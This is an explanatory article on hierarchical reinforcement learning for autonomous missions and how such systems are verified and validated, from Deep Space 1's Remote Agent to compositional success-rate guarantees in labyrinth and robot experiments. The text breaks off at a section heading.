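# Hierarchical reinforcement learning for autonomous missions, and how it is verified and validated

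## Hierarchical reinforcement learning and what verification and validation ask of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits that behaviour into levels. An upper level chooses the next subtask, such as crossing a room or photographing a target, and a separate subtask policy carries it out until it ends. Researchers have applied the idea to satellites, drones and combat aircraft, where people already plan missions as a series of subtasks. Somebody has to show that such a system will behave acceptably before it flies, and this is much easier to do for one subtask than for the whole mission.

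### A mission managed by hand-written software

Mission management means choosing and ordering the actions of a vehicle, or a team of vehicles, during a mission. Steering and stabilising the vehicle is a separate job, which conventional control software usually does. NASA's Remote Agent is an early and well-documented example of mission management by computer. Programmers wrote its rules and models by hand, and none were learned. In May 1999 it took control of Deep Space 1, a probe that NASA had launched in October 1998 to test new technology.

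*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes this division of labour. The Mission Manager held a long-range profile of goals. It combined the goals for the next stretch of time with a forecast of the spacecraft's state and passed the problem to a planner, which produced a timetable of activities. An executive then broke each activity into commands for the flight software and checked the results, with help from a fault-diagnosis module. In the two-day scenario flown that May, the activities were long turns to point the camera at asteroids, photographing them for navigation, and about 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine. The team also simulated a fault, a camera switch stuck in the "on" position. When the camera failed to switch off, the planner had to produce a new timetable that left it on.

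At about seven in the morning on 18 May, less than a day into the run, the ground team saw that Remote Agent had not shut off the ion engine as expected. Two concurrent threads in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that one thread checked a counter for new events, found none, and went to sleep. If an event arrived between the check and the sleep, the thread missed it. The other thread could send no further event until the first signalled it, so the two deadlocked. The programmers had left out a critical section, which is code that the scheduler may not interrupt. More than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground had never produced the deadlock. Engineers found the fault by late afternoon and wrote a patch, but the Deep Space 1 project declined to send it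 up because it had not been tested enough. On the Friday, the unpatched software flew a new six-hour scenario and completed the remaining objectives.

### States, rewards and options

The mathematics of the learned versions starts from the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. At each step the system is in a state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and returns a reward r, a single number. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π is the rule that maps states to actions, nowadays usually a neural network. Its value in a state is the total reward to expect from there on:

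Vπ(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

E stands for an average over all possible futures. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Learning means searching for a policy with the highest value.

Long missions are hard to learn because so many steps lie between a choice and its consequence. A controller that decides 10 times a second takes 36,000 actions in an hour. When a monolithic policy (a single policy trained on the whole mission) is used, the learning algorithm has to determine which of those actions earned a reward that may arrive only at the end. If the hour is divided into subtasks of about five minutes, the upper level makes only a dozen choices. With four alternatives at every choice, a dozen choices allow about 16.8 million different sequences, while 36,000 choices allow a number of sequences that is 21,675 digits long. No learning algorithm tries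 them all, but the gap gives an idea of how much searching the hierarchy saves.

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives the standard definition of a subtask, which it calls an option. An option has three parts: a set I of states in which it may start, a policy π that picks actions while it runs, and a termination function β that gives the probability that it stops in each state. One example in the paper is a robot docking with its battery charger. The option may start wherever the charger is in sight, and it stops when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger.

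Losing sight of the charger also ends the option, so an option can end without succeeding. Anyone checking such a system needs to distinguish termination from success. The set I gives the subtask's entry conditions. The subtask's exit conditions, the states in which it counts as completed, are only some of the states in which β may end it.

An upper level that chooses among options makes decisions of unequal length, and its value equation has to allow for that:

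V(s) = maxₒ E[ r + γᵏ V(s′) ]

The maximum runs over the options o that may start in s. The chosen option lasts k steps, collects a discounted reward r on the way and stops in state s′; k, r and s′ are all random. The main change from the equation for single actions is the exponent on γ, which discounts the value of s′ more the longer the option lasts. Suppose γ is 0.9999 and two options are available, neither of which collects any reward before it ends. The faster one takes 3,000 steps, or five minutes at 10 decisions a second, and ends in a state worth 100. Since 0.9999 to the power 3,000 is about 0.74, choosing it is worth about 74. The slower one ends in a better state, worth 120, but takes 6,000 steps, so choosing it is worth only about 66 and the upper level should choose the faster one.

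Sutton and colleagues showed that a Markov decision process with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, is a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions take varying amounts of time. Standard planning and learning algorithms for semi-Markov decision processes therefore apply, as long as the options stay fixed.

Their demonstration used a grid of four rooms in which a third of all moves go in the wrong direction. Each room had two predefined options, one for reaching each of its doorways. When the planner used single moves, correct values spread outward from the goal by one cell per pass, so most cells still had the value zero after two passes. With the doorway options, values spread across the whole grid in two passes. When the experimenters moved the goal to the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not reach it because they lead only to doorways, so the planner also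 needed single moves.

A hierarchy can rule out the best behaviour, or even every acceptable one. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fixed door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door, where a more flexible policy might find the necessary push and jiggle. The paper also describes the problem of commitment, in which the upper level usually waits for an option to finish before choosing again, even if the option has become a bad idea halfway through. Sutton and colleagues proposed interrupting an option whenever switching has a higher estimated value than continuing. If the options are fixed and the values are correct, this never does worse than waiting. If the system is still learning its options, however, unrestricted interruption can teach it to stop every option after one step, which eliminates the hierarchy.

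Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed feudal learning, a predecessor of options, in 1993. In feudal learning, managers at one level set tasks for the level below and reward it for carrying them out. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008) describes MAXQ, which Dietterich developed at the end of the 1990s. The programmer defines a tree of subtasks, each with its own stopping rule and local reward, and the algorithm learns the value of the whole task as a sum of the values of its parts. In later designs, the upper level and the subtask policies may each be learned, computed by a planner or written by hand, so it is worth asking which levels of a particular system were trained.

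### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation checks that the requirements and the test conditions match what the real mission needs. Remote Agent had problems with both. The deadlock was a verification failure, since the existing requirements already implied that the executive should not hang. The planner had a validation problem, which surfaced a few months before the flight. Nayak and colleagues recount that the planner's tests had assumed a turn of the spacecraft took at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour. Late in the project the team also had to compress a six-day scenario into two days, which removed the slack between activities. The planner worked as its designers intended, but in some situations it ran out of time before it found a plan.

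NASA also used the word "validation" more loosely. The experiment met all of its formal validation objectives (JPL, *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, 1999). Those objectives were capabilities to demonstrate in flight, such as replanning after a failure. A demonstration shows that the software can do something, but it does not measure how often the software will fail to do it, which matters more for a system meant to fly many missions.

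Evidence on that question comes from formal proof, from statistical testing, or from monitoring while the system is in use.

### Formal proof

A proof covers every case that its model contains. NASA tried one form of proof, model checking, on Remote Agent. A model checker is a program that works through every state that a simplified model of the software can reach. In 1997, two years before the flight, Havelund and colleagues applied the model checker SPIN to part of the executive. They reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, which took about 12 person-weeks, and SPIN exposed five errors. One had the same pattern as the 1999 deadlock, an unprotected gap between a check and a wait, but it was in a different part of the executive. Programmers wrote the code that hung in flight after the 1997 analysis ended. When the group examined the flight code over a weekend in May 1999, without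 being told where the fault was, they found it. The technique could have caught the deadlock before the flight if someone had applied it to that code.

Verifying a learned policy means verifying a neural network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies verification methods partly by the type of result they give and the length of time they cover. Formal methods give results that hold for every input in a stated region, while probabilistic methods estimate or bound the chance of a violation. Single-step methods examine one decision of the network, and multi-step methods follow the policy and its environment through time.

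A typical single-step question is whether, when a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, any sensor reading within the noise of that situation makes the network score "forward" higher than both "left" and "right". Software can search for such a reading, or compute limits on the scores that hold for all the readings at once. Even this question is NP-hard, and in the worst case the computation needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the size of the network. Approximation can be much faster. The survey reports that on an aircraft collision-avoidance task called VCAS, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs that lead to unsafe outputs, while a probabilistic method mapped 90.5 per cent of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 per cent.

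These methods are hard to extend to a long mission. A single-step proof covers only one decision, and a policy whose error is tolerable at each step can still steer the robot into a wall after a few hundred steps. A multi-step proof has to show that no run from any permitted start reaches an unsafe state, so it needs a model of the environment as well as the network. One common technique computes a region that is certain to contain every state the system could be in after one step, then feeds that region through the network and the model to get the next region, and repeats this for each later step. Each region is slightly too large, and the excess accumulates. If the region's width grew by 1 per cent at each decision, then after one minute at 10 decisions a second it would be about 390 times as wide as at the start, and the proof would have to allow for positions the robot could never reach.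 Splitting the region into smaller pieces gives tighter bounds, but the number of pieces to compute keeps growing.

Requirements about the order of events are even harder to verify. To check "photograph the target before turning for home", the verifier has to track progress through the requirement as well as the vehicle's state, and the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original. Marzari and colleagues add that multi-step verification still has no standard benchmarks, so existing methods are hard to compare.

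Hierarchies appeal to people who verify systems in large part because a proof may be feasible over one short subtask even when it is infeasible over an hour of operation.

### How many clean runs are enough

Statistical testing does not require access to the system's internals. The tester runs the policy many times, usually in simulation, and counts the failures. Each run, from a start state to an end, is called a rollout. A short calculation gives the number of rollouts required if none fails.

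Suppose that each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs in a row all succeed is (1−p)ⁿ. The tester wants to claim that p is below some limit q. A system exactly at the limit would pass by luck with probability (1−q)ⁿ, and a worse system would pass less often than that. The tester therefore chooses n so that this chance is no larger than α, the accepted risk of passing a system that is too unreliable:

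(1−q)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1−q) ≤ ln(α). Since ln(1−q) is negative, dividing by it turns the inequality round:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1−q)

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, q is 0.001 and α is 0.05. The formula gives 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 runs without a failure. A limit of 1 in 10,000 needs 29,956. If even one run fails, the test no longer supports the claim. A test plan that allows one failure from the outset needs about 4,740 runs for the 1-in-1,000 limit.

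A fast simulator can complete 2,995 runs easily, but that many may be impractical on realistic hardware. Nayak and colleagues could run only 10 tests in four weeks on one of Deep Space 1's high-fidelity testbeds, because it had to run in real time and other teams needed it too. At that pace, 2,995 tests would have taken 23 years. The team ran most of its variations on cheaper, lower-fidelity machines and reserved the high-fidelity testbeds for the expected course of the mission.

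The formula also assumes that the runs are a fair sample of the conditions in the mission, and in the case of the deadlock they were not. The two threads had raced each other thousands of times on the ground without locking up, which, taken at face value, would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 per race. But Havelund and colleagues point out that the timing of concurrent threads is highly sensitive to the machine and to whatever else is running on it, and the ground machines did not reproduce the conditions in flight. This is a validation problem, because more races on the same machines would have raised the statistical confidence without making the claim any truer of the spacecraft.

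Tests chosen with knowledge of the system can work better than tests chosen at random. Late in the project, the Remote Agent team worked out by hand 25 moments at which the form of the plan would change, then ran 88 tests of the planner at, near and between those moments. They found two new bugs and learned that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 per cent of all possible start times, so they prepared a contingency procedure for that failure. If they had drawn 88 start times at random, they would have had about a 64 per cent chance of missing it.

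### Monitoring in use

Monitoring during operation covers situations that the evidence gathered before deployment does not. Remote Agent had a simple form of monitoring, in which a single command from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection could shut it off. Learned systems have more elaborate forms, such as shields, which block or replace a policy's unsafe choices, and run-time assurance, which hands control to a trusted backup when the system nears a limit. The guarantee then depends on the monitor, which may be far simpler than the policy and easier to verify.

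However, a monitor reacts only to the conditions its designers specified. During the deadlock, the spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger, but the mission had gone wrong, and people noticed this by reading telemetry. Similarly, a filter that reliably prevents collisions can leave a drone hovering safely until its low battery forces it to return without delivering its parcel.

### Three difficulties of learned hierarchies

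The problems described so far would arise in any complex autonomous system. Splitting a learned system into levels adds others, all of which concern how to use evidence about the parts to draw conclusions about the whole.

A handover is the moment when one subtask ends and the next begins, together with the system's state at that moment. The states that occur at handovers depend on the upper level. For example, a landing policy might pass 2,995 simulated landings that all start from a slow hover. An upper level trained to save time may then learn to call for a landing while the drone is still moving fast. The test results would still be correct for landings from a slow hover, but they would no longer describe the landings the drone makes. Marzari and colleagues observe that any learned policy shapes the distribution of states it later encounters. In a hierarchy, one level shapes the states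 that another encounters, and the developers of the two levels may never have compared their assumptions.

Retraining one level can invalidate the evidence gathered about the other. A retrained landing policy may take longer or stop in different places, which makes the upper level's estimates of a landing's value out of date. Retraining the upper level changes the states from which landings begin. Klissarov and colleagues list this problem, known as non-stationarity, among the field's open challenges. New training may also damage abilities that the same network learned earlier, which Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, treat as one of the central obstacles to learning after deployment. The Remote Agent team faced a milder version of the problem with hand-written code. Its change board rejected 18 of 66 requested changes,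 including 6 of the last 10, because every fix required retesting that the schedule no longer allowed. The programmers could at least show the board which lines they wanted to change, whereas retraining a neural network may change every weight in it.

A system can also meet every subtask requirement and still miss the mission requirement. Probabilities of success multiply, so twelve independent subtasks that each succeed 99 per cent of the time complete the mission only 89 per cent of the time. Even if every subtask succeeds and stays within a limit of 10 per cent of the battery, the twelve together can need 120 per cent. Dietterich identified a subtler form of the problem in MAXQ, whose learning algorithm converges to what he called a recursively optimal policy. Each subtask's policy is optimal for its local reward, given the subtasks below it, but the overall policy may not be optimal.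 For example, a robot told to leave a room may take the nearest door even though the far door would have put it closer to its goal. Dietterich noted that this does not happen when a subtask can end in only one state. A designer can get closer to that condition by narrowing the exit conditions, but this makes them harder for the subtask policy to meet.

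## A labyrinth task divided into subtasks with required success rates

A designer can calculate the subtask requirements from the mission requirement, so that together they meet it. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) gave a method for doing this, with a proof, for missions that must reach a goal with at least a given probability. Its example is a simulated labyrinth, where the system starts in the top left corner and must reach a goal in the bottom left corner with a probability of at least 0.95. Some rooms contain lava, and touching it ends the mission in failure. Each subtask is to cross one room. Reinforcement learning produces the subtask policies, while a planner computes the upper level, which chooses the route from room to room.

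### Subsystems that fit together

Neary and colleagues describe each subtask and its policy as a subsystem with four parts: a set I of entry conditions, a set F of exit conditions, a time limit T and a policy π. The designer fixes the first three in advance, and training supplies the policy. A subsystem resembles an option, but it can end in only two ways. It succeeds if it reaches a state in F, and the upper level then chooses again. It fails if it runs out of time, and the mission stops.

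The subtask specification sets a minimum success rate p:

P(reach F within T, starting from s) ≥ p, for every s in I

The success rate must be at least p from every entry condition, so whether a policy meets the specification depends on its lowest rate. A policy that crosses a room 99.9 per cent of the time from the middle of a doorway, but only 80 per cent of the time from its left edge, satisfies the specification only if p is at most 0.8.

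A collection of subsystems is composable if the exit conditions of each one lie either entirely inside the entry conditions of any other or entirely outside them:

Fᵢ ⊆ Iⱼ or Fᵢ ∩ Iⱼ = ∅, for every pair i, j

Suppose a drone's cruise subtask may end at any speed up to 3 metres per second, but its landing subtask may start only below 1 metre per second. Some successful cruises would then leave the drone moving too fast to begin landing, so the two subtasks are not composable. The designer must either tighten the exit conditions of the cruise or train the landing policy from higher speeds. The designer can find this problem before training anything, because the check needs only the subtasks' exit and entry conditions.

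During operation, something must also detect when the system has reached an exit condition, and Neary and colleagues assume that this detection works. A robot that relies only on camera images might need a separate detector, and the proof does not account for that detector's mistakes.

### The high-level model

The planner works with a simplified map of the labyrinth, which Neary and colleagues call the high-level model. This model merges states from which exactly the same subsystems can start. The goal has its own state, and all states from which no subsystem can start become a single failure state. The remaining states correspond roughly to the labyrinth's doorways. Composability ensures that all the exit conditions of a subsystem fall within one state of the model, so completing a given subtask always leads to the same high-level state.

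Running a subsystem moves the model to that place with probability p and to the failure state with probability 1−p. Each subsystem's p is a separate unknown in the model. These probabilities serve as targets before training, and the developers replace them with measured success rates afterward.

Theorem 1 connects this map to the labyrinth. If every subsystem reaches its exit conditions in time with at least its probability p, from every one of its entry conditions, then for any plan

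P(the real system reaches the goal) ≥ P(the high-level model reaches the goal)

On a route through two rooms with success rates of at least p₁ and p₂, the system crosses the first room with probability at least p₁. It may leave in any of several exit states, but composability makes each of them an entry condition of the second room. The chance of crossing the second room is at least p₂ from each of these states, so the average chance is also at least p₂, however often each state occurs. The system therefore crosses both rooms with probability at least p₁p₂, and the same argument extends to further rooms. If the plan chooses at random between routes, the total probability of success is the sum of the probabilities for the separate routes. The published proof follows this pattern, using induction along each route and then summing over all routes.

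The theorem does not assume that the subtasks succeed or fail independently. A ball that rolls out of one room quickly may be more likely to hit the lava in the next, but p₂ already holds for the fastest exit that the first room allows. Because p₂ has to hold for the worst entry condition, it is harder to measure than the policy's average success rate.

### Dividing the 0.95

The planner looks for the targets with the smallest sum that still allow some plan to reach the goal with probability 0.95. Its other variables are the expected number of times each subsystem runs from each place on the map. One set of constraints makes expected departures from each place equal expected arrivals, counting the start of the mission as one arrival. These constraints multiply an unknown success rate by an unknown expected count, so the problem is bilinear. Neary and colleagues solved it with Gurobi, a commercial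 optimisation program that finds the global optimum for problems of this size.

On a single route, the success-rate targets must multiply to 0.95, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. A route of four rooms needs 0.987 in each, for a sum of 3.95, while a route of five rooms needs 0.990 in each, for a sum of 4.95. The planner therefore starts with the shortest route. It gives rooms off that route a target of zero, so their policies need no training.

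Training then alternates with planning:

1. The planner computes a target for each subsystem.
2. The program picks the subsystem whose measured success rate is furthest below its target.
3. It trains that subsystem for 50,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Each attempt starts from a random entry condition.
4. It tests the new policy with 300 rollouts, also from random entry conditions, and records the success rate.
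5. If the subsystem has used up its budget of 500,000 training steps, its latest success rate becomes a ceiling, and the planner may no longer set a higher target for it.
6. The planner finds the best route for the measured rates. If the predicted success rate of the mission exceeds 0.95, training ends. Otherwise the loop starts again with new targets.

The loop also ends if no set of targets below the ceilings can reach 0.95. The designer can then change the permitted failure rate, extend the training budget or divide the task further.

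The reward in the grid version is 1 for reaching an exit condition and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected reward would equal the probability of success, so training would maximise the same quantity that the specification uses. But the experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, which also rewards speed. A successful crossing that takes 20 steps longer receives about 18 per cent less discounted reward, so a slower path around the lava must be considerably safer to have the higher expected value.

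### What happened in the labyrinth

The first version of the labyrinth is a grid with 1,600 states, each a combination of position and orientation. The system can turn left, turn right or move forward, and 10 per cent of the time it slips and performs one of the other actions. The designers defined 12 subsystems.

The planner began with the shortest route, straight down through the lava rooms, which uses subsystems 0, 4, 5 and 9. After 600,000 training steps, the targets were 1.0 for subsystems 5 and 9 and 0.97 for subsystems 0 and 4. The planner revises these targets based on measured success rates. Once two subsystems have a measured rate of 1.0, the other two need only about 0.975 each, because 0.975 squared is 0.95.

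Subsystem 4, which crosses the upper lava room, never reached its target. When its budget ran out, 800,000 steps into the overall training, its measured success rate was 0.88, so no route through that room could have a predicted success rate above 0.88. The planner switched to a longer route that avoids the lava, using subsystems 1, 3, 8, 10 and 11, and set a target of 0.99 for each. Once all five had met their targets, the mission's success rate rose above 0.95. Throughout training, the predicted mission success rates stayed close to the rates measured by running the complete system.

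Neary and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10 different random seeds. In some runs subsystem 4 learned to pass the lava about 80 per cent of the time, and in others it never learned to pass it. Subsystem 4 missed its target in every run, but the overall system still met the 0.95 requirement after about 1.4 million steps each time.

A monolithic policy trained with the same algorithm and network design needed about 30 million steps, compared with fewer than 2 million for the divided system. The paper calls this comparison unfair because only the divided system was given the doorway locations. A fairer test would give the monolithic policy intermediate rewards at the same doorways.

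*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to policies that see only a 140-by-140-pixel image of their immediate surroundings. The planner again tried the lava route first. This time subsystem 4 reached 0.94, which gave a predicted mission success rate of 0.91, and the planner again switched to the longer route. Neary and colleagues had blamed random slips for the earlier stall at 0.88. But the earlier policy knew its exact position, so it could do anything that a policy with a local image can do, and the 0.88 was probably a limit of that training run rather than of the room. A developer who mistakes a ceiling in the planner's model for a physical limit, when it only reflects what training achieved within its budget, may abandon a good route.

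In a third version, the system rolls a ball through the labyrinth in a physics simulator. Each entry or exit condition requires the ball to be within half a metre of a given point and moving at no more than half a metre per second. A reward only at the exit was too sparse to learn from, so the experimenters also subtracted a penalty that grew with the distance from the exit. This created an incentive to roll into the lava, which ends the attempt and stops the penalties, so they added another penalty for touching lava. The divided system met the 0.95 requirement after about 450,000 steps. The monolithic policy had not met it after more than 13 million steps, although it again lacked the information about doorways.

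### What 300 rollouts per room can support

Theorem 1 concerns true success rates, but the experimenters had only estimates from rollouts. Suppose that 297 of 300 rollouts succeed in each of the five rooms on the final route. The measured rate is then 0.99 per room, and 0.99 to the fifth power is 0.951. The mission appears to meet its requirement, but only by 0.001, which leaves almost no room for sampling error.

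To allow for such error, a tester can replace each measured rate with a lower bound. If each of the five bounds holds with 99 per cent confidence, all five hold together with at least 95 per cent confidence, because the chance that any of them fails is at most 5 per cent. For 297 successes in 300 attempts, the exact binomial bound is 0.967 per room, the success rate at which 297 or more successes would have a probability of 1 per cent. Multiplying the bounds for the five rooms gives 0.845.

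Neary and colleagues mention a simpler tool, Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the bound

true rate ≥ measured rate − √( ln(1/α) / 2n )

With 300 rollouts (n) and an accepted risk of 1 per cent (α), the term after the minus sign is 0.088. The bound is then 0.902 for each room but only 0.60 for the mission. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable results possible, which occur at success rates near one half, so its bound is unnecessarily low for policies that almost always succeed.

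| How the tester treats 297 successes in 300 | Each room | Five rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate, no allowance for error | 0.990 | 0.951 |
| Exact binomial bound | 0.967 | 0.845 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.902 | 0.60 |

If only this one route matters, the tester can get a tighter bound by pooling the results. The tester combines the first rollout from each of the five rooms into one imaginary mission, the second from each room into another, and so on up to 300. The 15 failures can make at most 15 of these missions fail, and the exact 95 per cent lower confidence bound for 285 successes in 300 is 0.924. This is still below 0.95, and pooling gives no figures for individual rooms that a planner could use on another route.

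More testing would solve this part of the problem. Each of the five rooms needs a true success rate of 0.9898. By the formula for failure-free runs, 449 rollouts per room without a failure would establish that rate for all five rooms simultaneously.

The training loop introduces a further bias because it tests each policy repeatedly and stops at the first good result. A policy whose true success rate has settled at 0.98 has about a 15 per cent chance of succeeding in at least 297 of 300 rollouts. The training budget allows up to 10 such tests, so the policy has about an 80 per cent chance of passing at least once. After a lucky pass, it no longer has the largest gap to its target, so the program may never test it again. Five rooms with such policies would give a mission success rate of 0.90. Running a fresh set of rollouts after training would remove this bias. The close match between predicted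 and measured mission success suggests that the bias was small in the labyrinth, but a close match on a plot cannot distinguish a true rate of 0.95 from one of 0.93. To support a rate of 0.95 with 95 per cent confidence, no more than 8 of 300 complete missions may fail.

### An average is not a worst case

The theorem needs a success rate that holds from every entry condition, but all of these bounds come from rollouts that started from randomly chosen entry conditions. Those rollouts measure the average success rate across entry conditions, so running more of the same kind would not fix the problem.

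Suppose a room has 100 entry states, and its policy always succeeds from 99 of them and always fails from the last one. With random starts, the average success rate is 0.99 and a typical test produces 297 successes in 300, but the worst-case success rate is zero. If the policy for the previous room always leaves the system in that last state, the mission always fails, even though both rooms passed their tests. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their rollouts give "only rough estimates" of the lower bound, particularly for the rolling ball, which has infinitely many entry conditions. They argue that the estimates were good enough for planning, and the results support this. A planner can still choose sensible routes when its figures are slightly wrong, but a guarantee of 0.95 requires true lower bounds.

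In a grid, testers can run separate tests from each entry state. If each of the five rooms had four entry states, they would need 585 clean rollouts from each of the 20 states, or 11,700 in total. They cannot test every entry state for a ball with a continuous position and speed, so they would need a proof that covers whole regions of states. The computation required for such proofs grows quickly. Marzari and colleagues describe PT-LiRPA, a probabilistic method that needs less computation and bounds the chance of an unsafe action across a region of inputs, but the bound applies to single decisions, not to crossing a whole room. Another approach obtains the bounds from a simplified model learned together with each policy.

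Testers can also change where the rollouts start. If they run the first room's policy many times, record the states in which it ends, and start the second room's tests from those states, they measure the average that applies to this route. The weights in the proof's weighted average are exactly the frequencies with which those states occur. Retraining the first room's policy, or entering the second room from somewhere else, changes the frequencies and makes the test out of date. A bound that holds from every entry condition would still hold after either change.

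This limitation matters most when developers reuse policies, which is one of the method's main advantages. Neary and colleagues built four labyrinths from the same six rooms in different arrangements. In the first, they trained three policies for a total of 150,000 steps. In the second, the planner reused two of them and required one new policy. By the fourth, the planner had a trained policy for every room on its route, and it predicted that the mission would meet the 0.95 requirement before the system had taken any steps there.

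That prediction would be a guarantee if it used true worst-case bounds, but if it uses averages over random entry conditions, it relies on the new sequence of rooms not favouring the bad entry states. In the second labyrinth, the experimenters ran the complete system and its success rate matched the model's prediction, which is good evidence for that arrangement. Running the whole mission in each new arrangement would automatically use the right handover states, and 59 missions without a failure would be enough to support a success rate of 0.95 with 95 per cent confidence, so this is wise whenever the mission is short enough to repeat. Subtask evidence is more useful when whole missions are too long or expensive to repeat 59 times, or when there are too many possible arrangements to test.

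### From the simulator to a ground robot

The theorem also applies only to the environment in which the success rates hold, so rates measured in a simulator support a claim only about the simulator. In *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Ellis and colleagues (2023) used the framework to drive a Warthog, a wheeled ground robot. They measured the subtasks' success rates again at each step towards the real robot.

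They trained the policies in a simple simulation of the robot's motion and the layout of the real site, which they had reconstructed from photographs. This simulation ran faster than real time, but it gave the policies the robot's exact position and speed. They then moved to a simulation that ran the robot's complete control software, Phoenix, from the US Army Research Laboratory. There, the policies had only estimates of position and were subject to the delays and errors that arise when many programs exchange messages. Such software usually cannot run faster than real time, so this simulation was suitable for testing but too slow for training. Finally, they ran the policies on the real robot, and they used the results from all three stages to update the high-level model.

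One subtask missed its specification on the real robot. The team retrained only that policy, and the system then completed the task consistently. With a monolithic policy, they would have had to change the overall training objective and start again. The entry and exit conditions help contain the effects of retraining, because worst-case bounds for the other subtasks remain valid as long as the new policy starts and ends within the same sets. The averages may still shift, since the new policy can reach the exit region at different places and speeds.

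If each run took two minutes, the robot would need about 15 hours to complete 449 runs of a single subtask without a failure, and it would have to repeat them all after every retraining.

### Redrawing the entry and exit conditions

The training loop can change a target or a route, but it cannot change the designer's entry and exit conditions. Sometimes those conditions cause a subtask to fail. For example, a goal region might include a room with no way out, or a start region might include places from which the goal is unreachable.

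*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that looks for such faults and redraws the sets. The designer writes the mission in SpectRL, a formal language for combining instructions of the form "reach this region while staying inside that one", either in sequence or as alternatives. The instructions translate into a graph whose nodes are regions and whose edges are subtasks, each with its own safe area. When a trained policy performs too poorly on an edge, AutoSpec collects runs of that policy and tries four kinds of change in turn. It retrains after each one and keeps the first that raises the success rate above a threshold.

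Its first attempt is to shrink the target region to the part that the runs actually reached, and to remove from the safe area the places where runs failed. If that does not work, it adds a waypoint, which it places around the midpoints of successful runs. Next it tries to shrink the start region by drawing a flat boundary between the starts that led to success and those that led to failure. Its last option is to send the system to the target through another region that is already in the graph. Ambadkar and colleagues built small tests, each with a fault that one of these changes should repair:

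| Fault in the original specification | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal region includes a blocked room | Shrink the target region | 15% | 85% |
| Shortest path uses a dangerous passage | Shrink the safe area | 30% | 75% |
| Path too long for one policy to learn | Add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| Some starts cannot reach the goal | Shrink the start region | 40% | 80% |

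They also prove that every run which satisfies the new specification satisfies the original one, so AutoSpec cannot raise the success rate by making the mission easier. The proof applies to individual runs and does not bound how often the system will satisfy either specification. AutoSpec is also not guaranteed to find a change that works. Ambadkar and colleagues point out that even the question of whether a given policy reaches a region with a required probability is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

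Shrinking the start region bears most directly on the worst-case problem. In the example with 100 entry states, it could remove the one state from which the policy always fails. The preceding subtask must then end in one of the other 99, and this smaller target may make it harder to learn. If the discarded states lie at the beginning of the mission, there is no earlier subtask to avoid them, and the mission will still fail whenever it starts there. A rise such as the one from 40 to 80 per cent therefore helps a mission only if something can keep the system out of the discarded states. AutoSpec also draws its boundary from a sample of runs, so it may leave some bad states in the start region.

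The largest tests used a grid of 100 rooms with randomly placed doors and regions. Over five such layouts, a learning algorithm called DiRL completed the mission about 20 per cent of the time without AutoSpec and 50 or 60 per cent of the time with it (the paper gives both numbers). AutoSpec also increased the average computing time from about 240 to 390 seconds. Most of the remaining failures came from a single transition in the middle of the mission, where random walls often left only a narrow or winding passage. AutoSpec typically raised the success rate of that transition from 10–15 per cent to 50–70 per cent.

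AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. When Ambadkar and colleagues replaced DiRL with LSTS, an algorithm that spreads its training across all the edges at once, several edges in a 100-room test never produced a successful run. AutoSpec could not refine those edges and reported that it had no usable samples.

Ambadkar and colleagues calculated the mission success rates in these experiments by multiplying the success rates of the edges along the best path, each measured over 1,000 rollouts. The rollouts started from points sampled across each start region, so the figures are again products of averages. The paper also cites an earlier method, CLAPS, which learns policies for SpectRL missions with formal guarantees of success. AutoSpec improves the specification and leaves proving a success rate to methods like CLAPS.

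## A planner computed over learned policies for single rooms

CLAPS, the method in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023), trains each subtask policy together with a certificate, a function of the state that gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of reaching the target safely. It assumes that the developers know the environment's transition probabilities. The method in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) needs only a simulator. It learns a small model of each room along with the room's policies, then computes the upper-level planner from those models.

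One example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse full of moving forklifts and workers. The designer supplies a map of the rooms and the doors between them but doesn't have to model how the forklifts move. For each door in each room, reinforcement learning produces a policy for leaving through that door without touching a hazard. When the robot enters a room, the planner picks a door, and the policy for that door runs until the robot leaves.

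### A small model of each room

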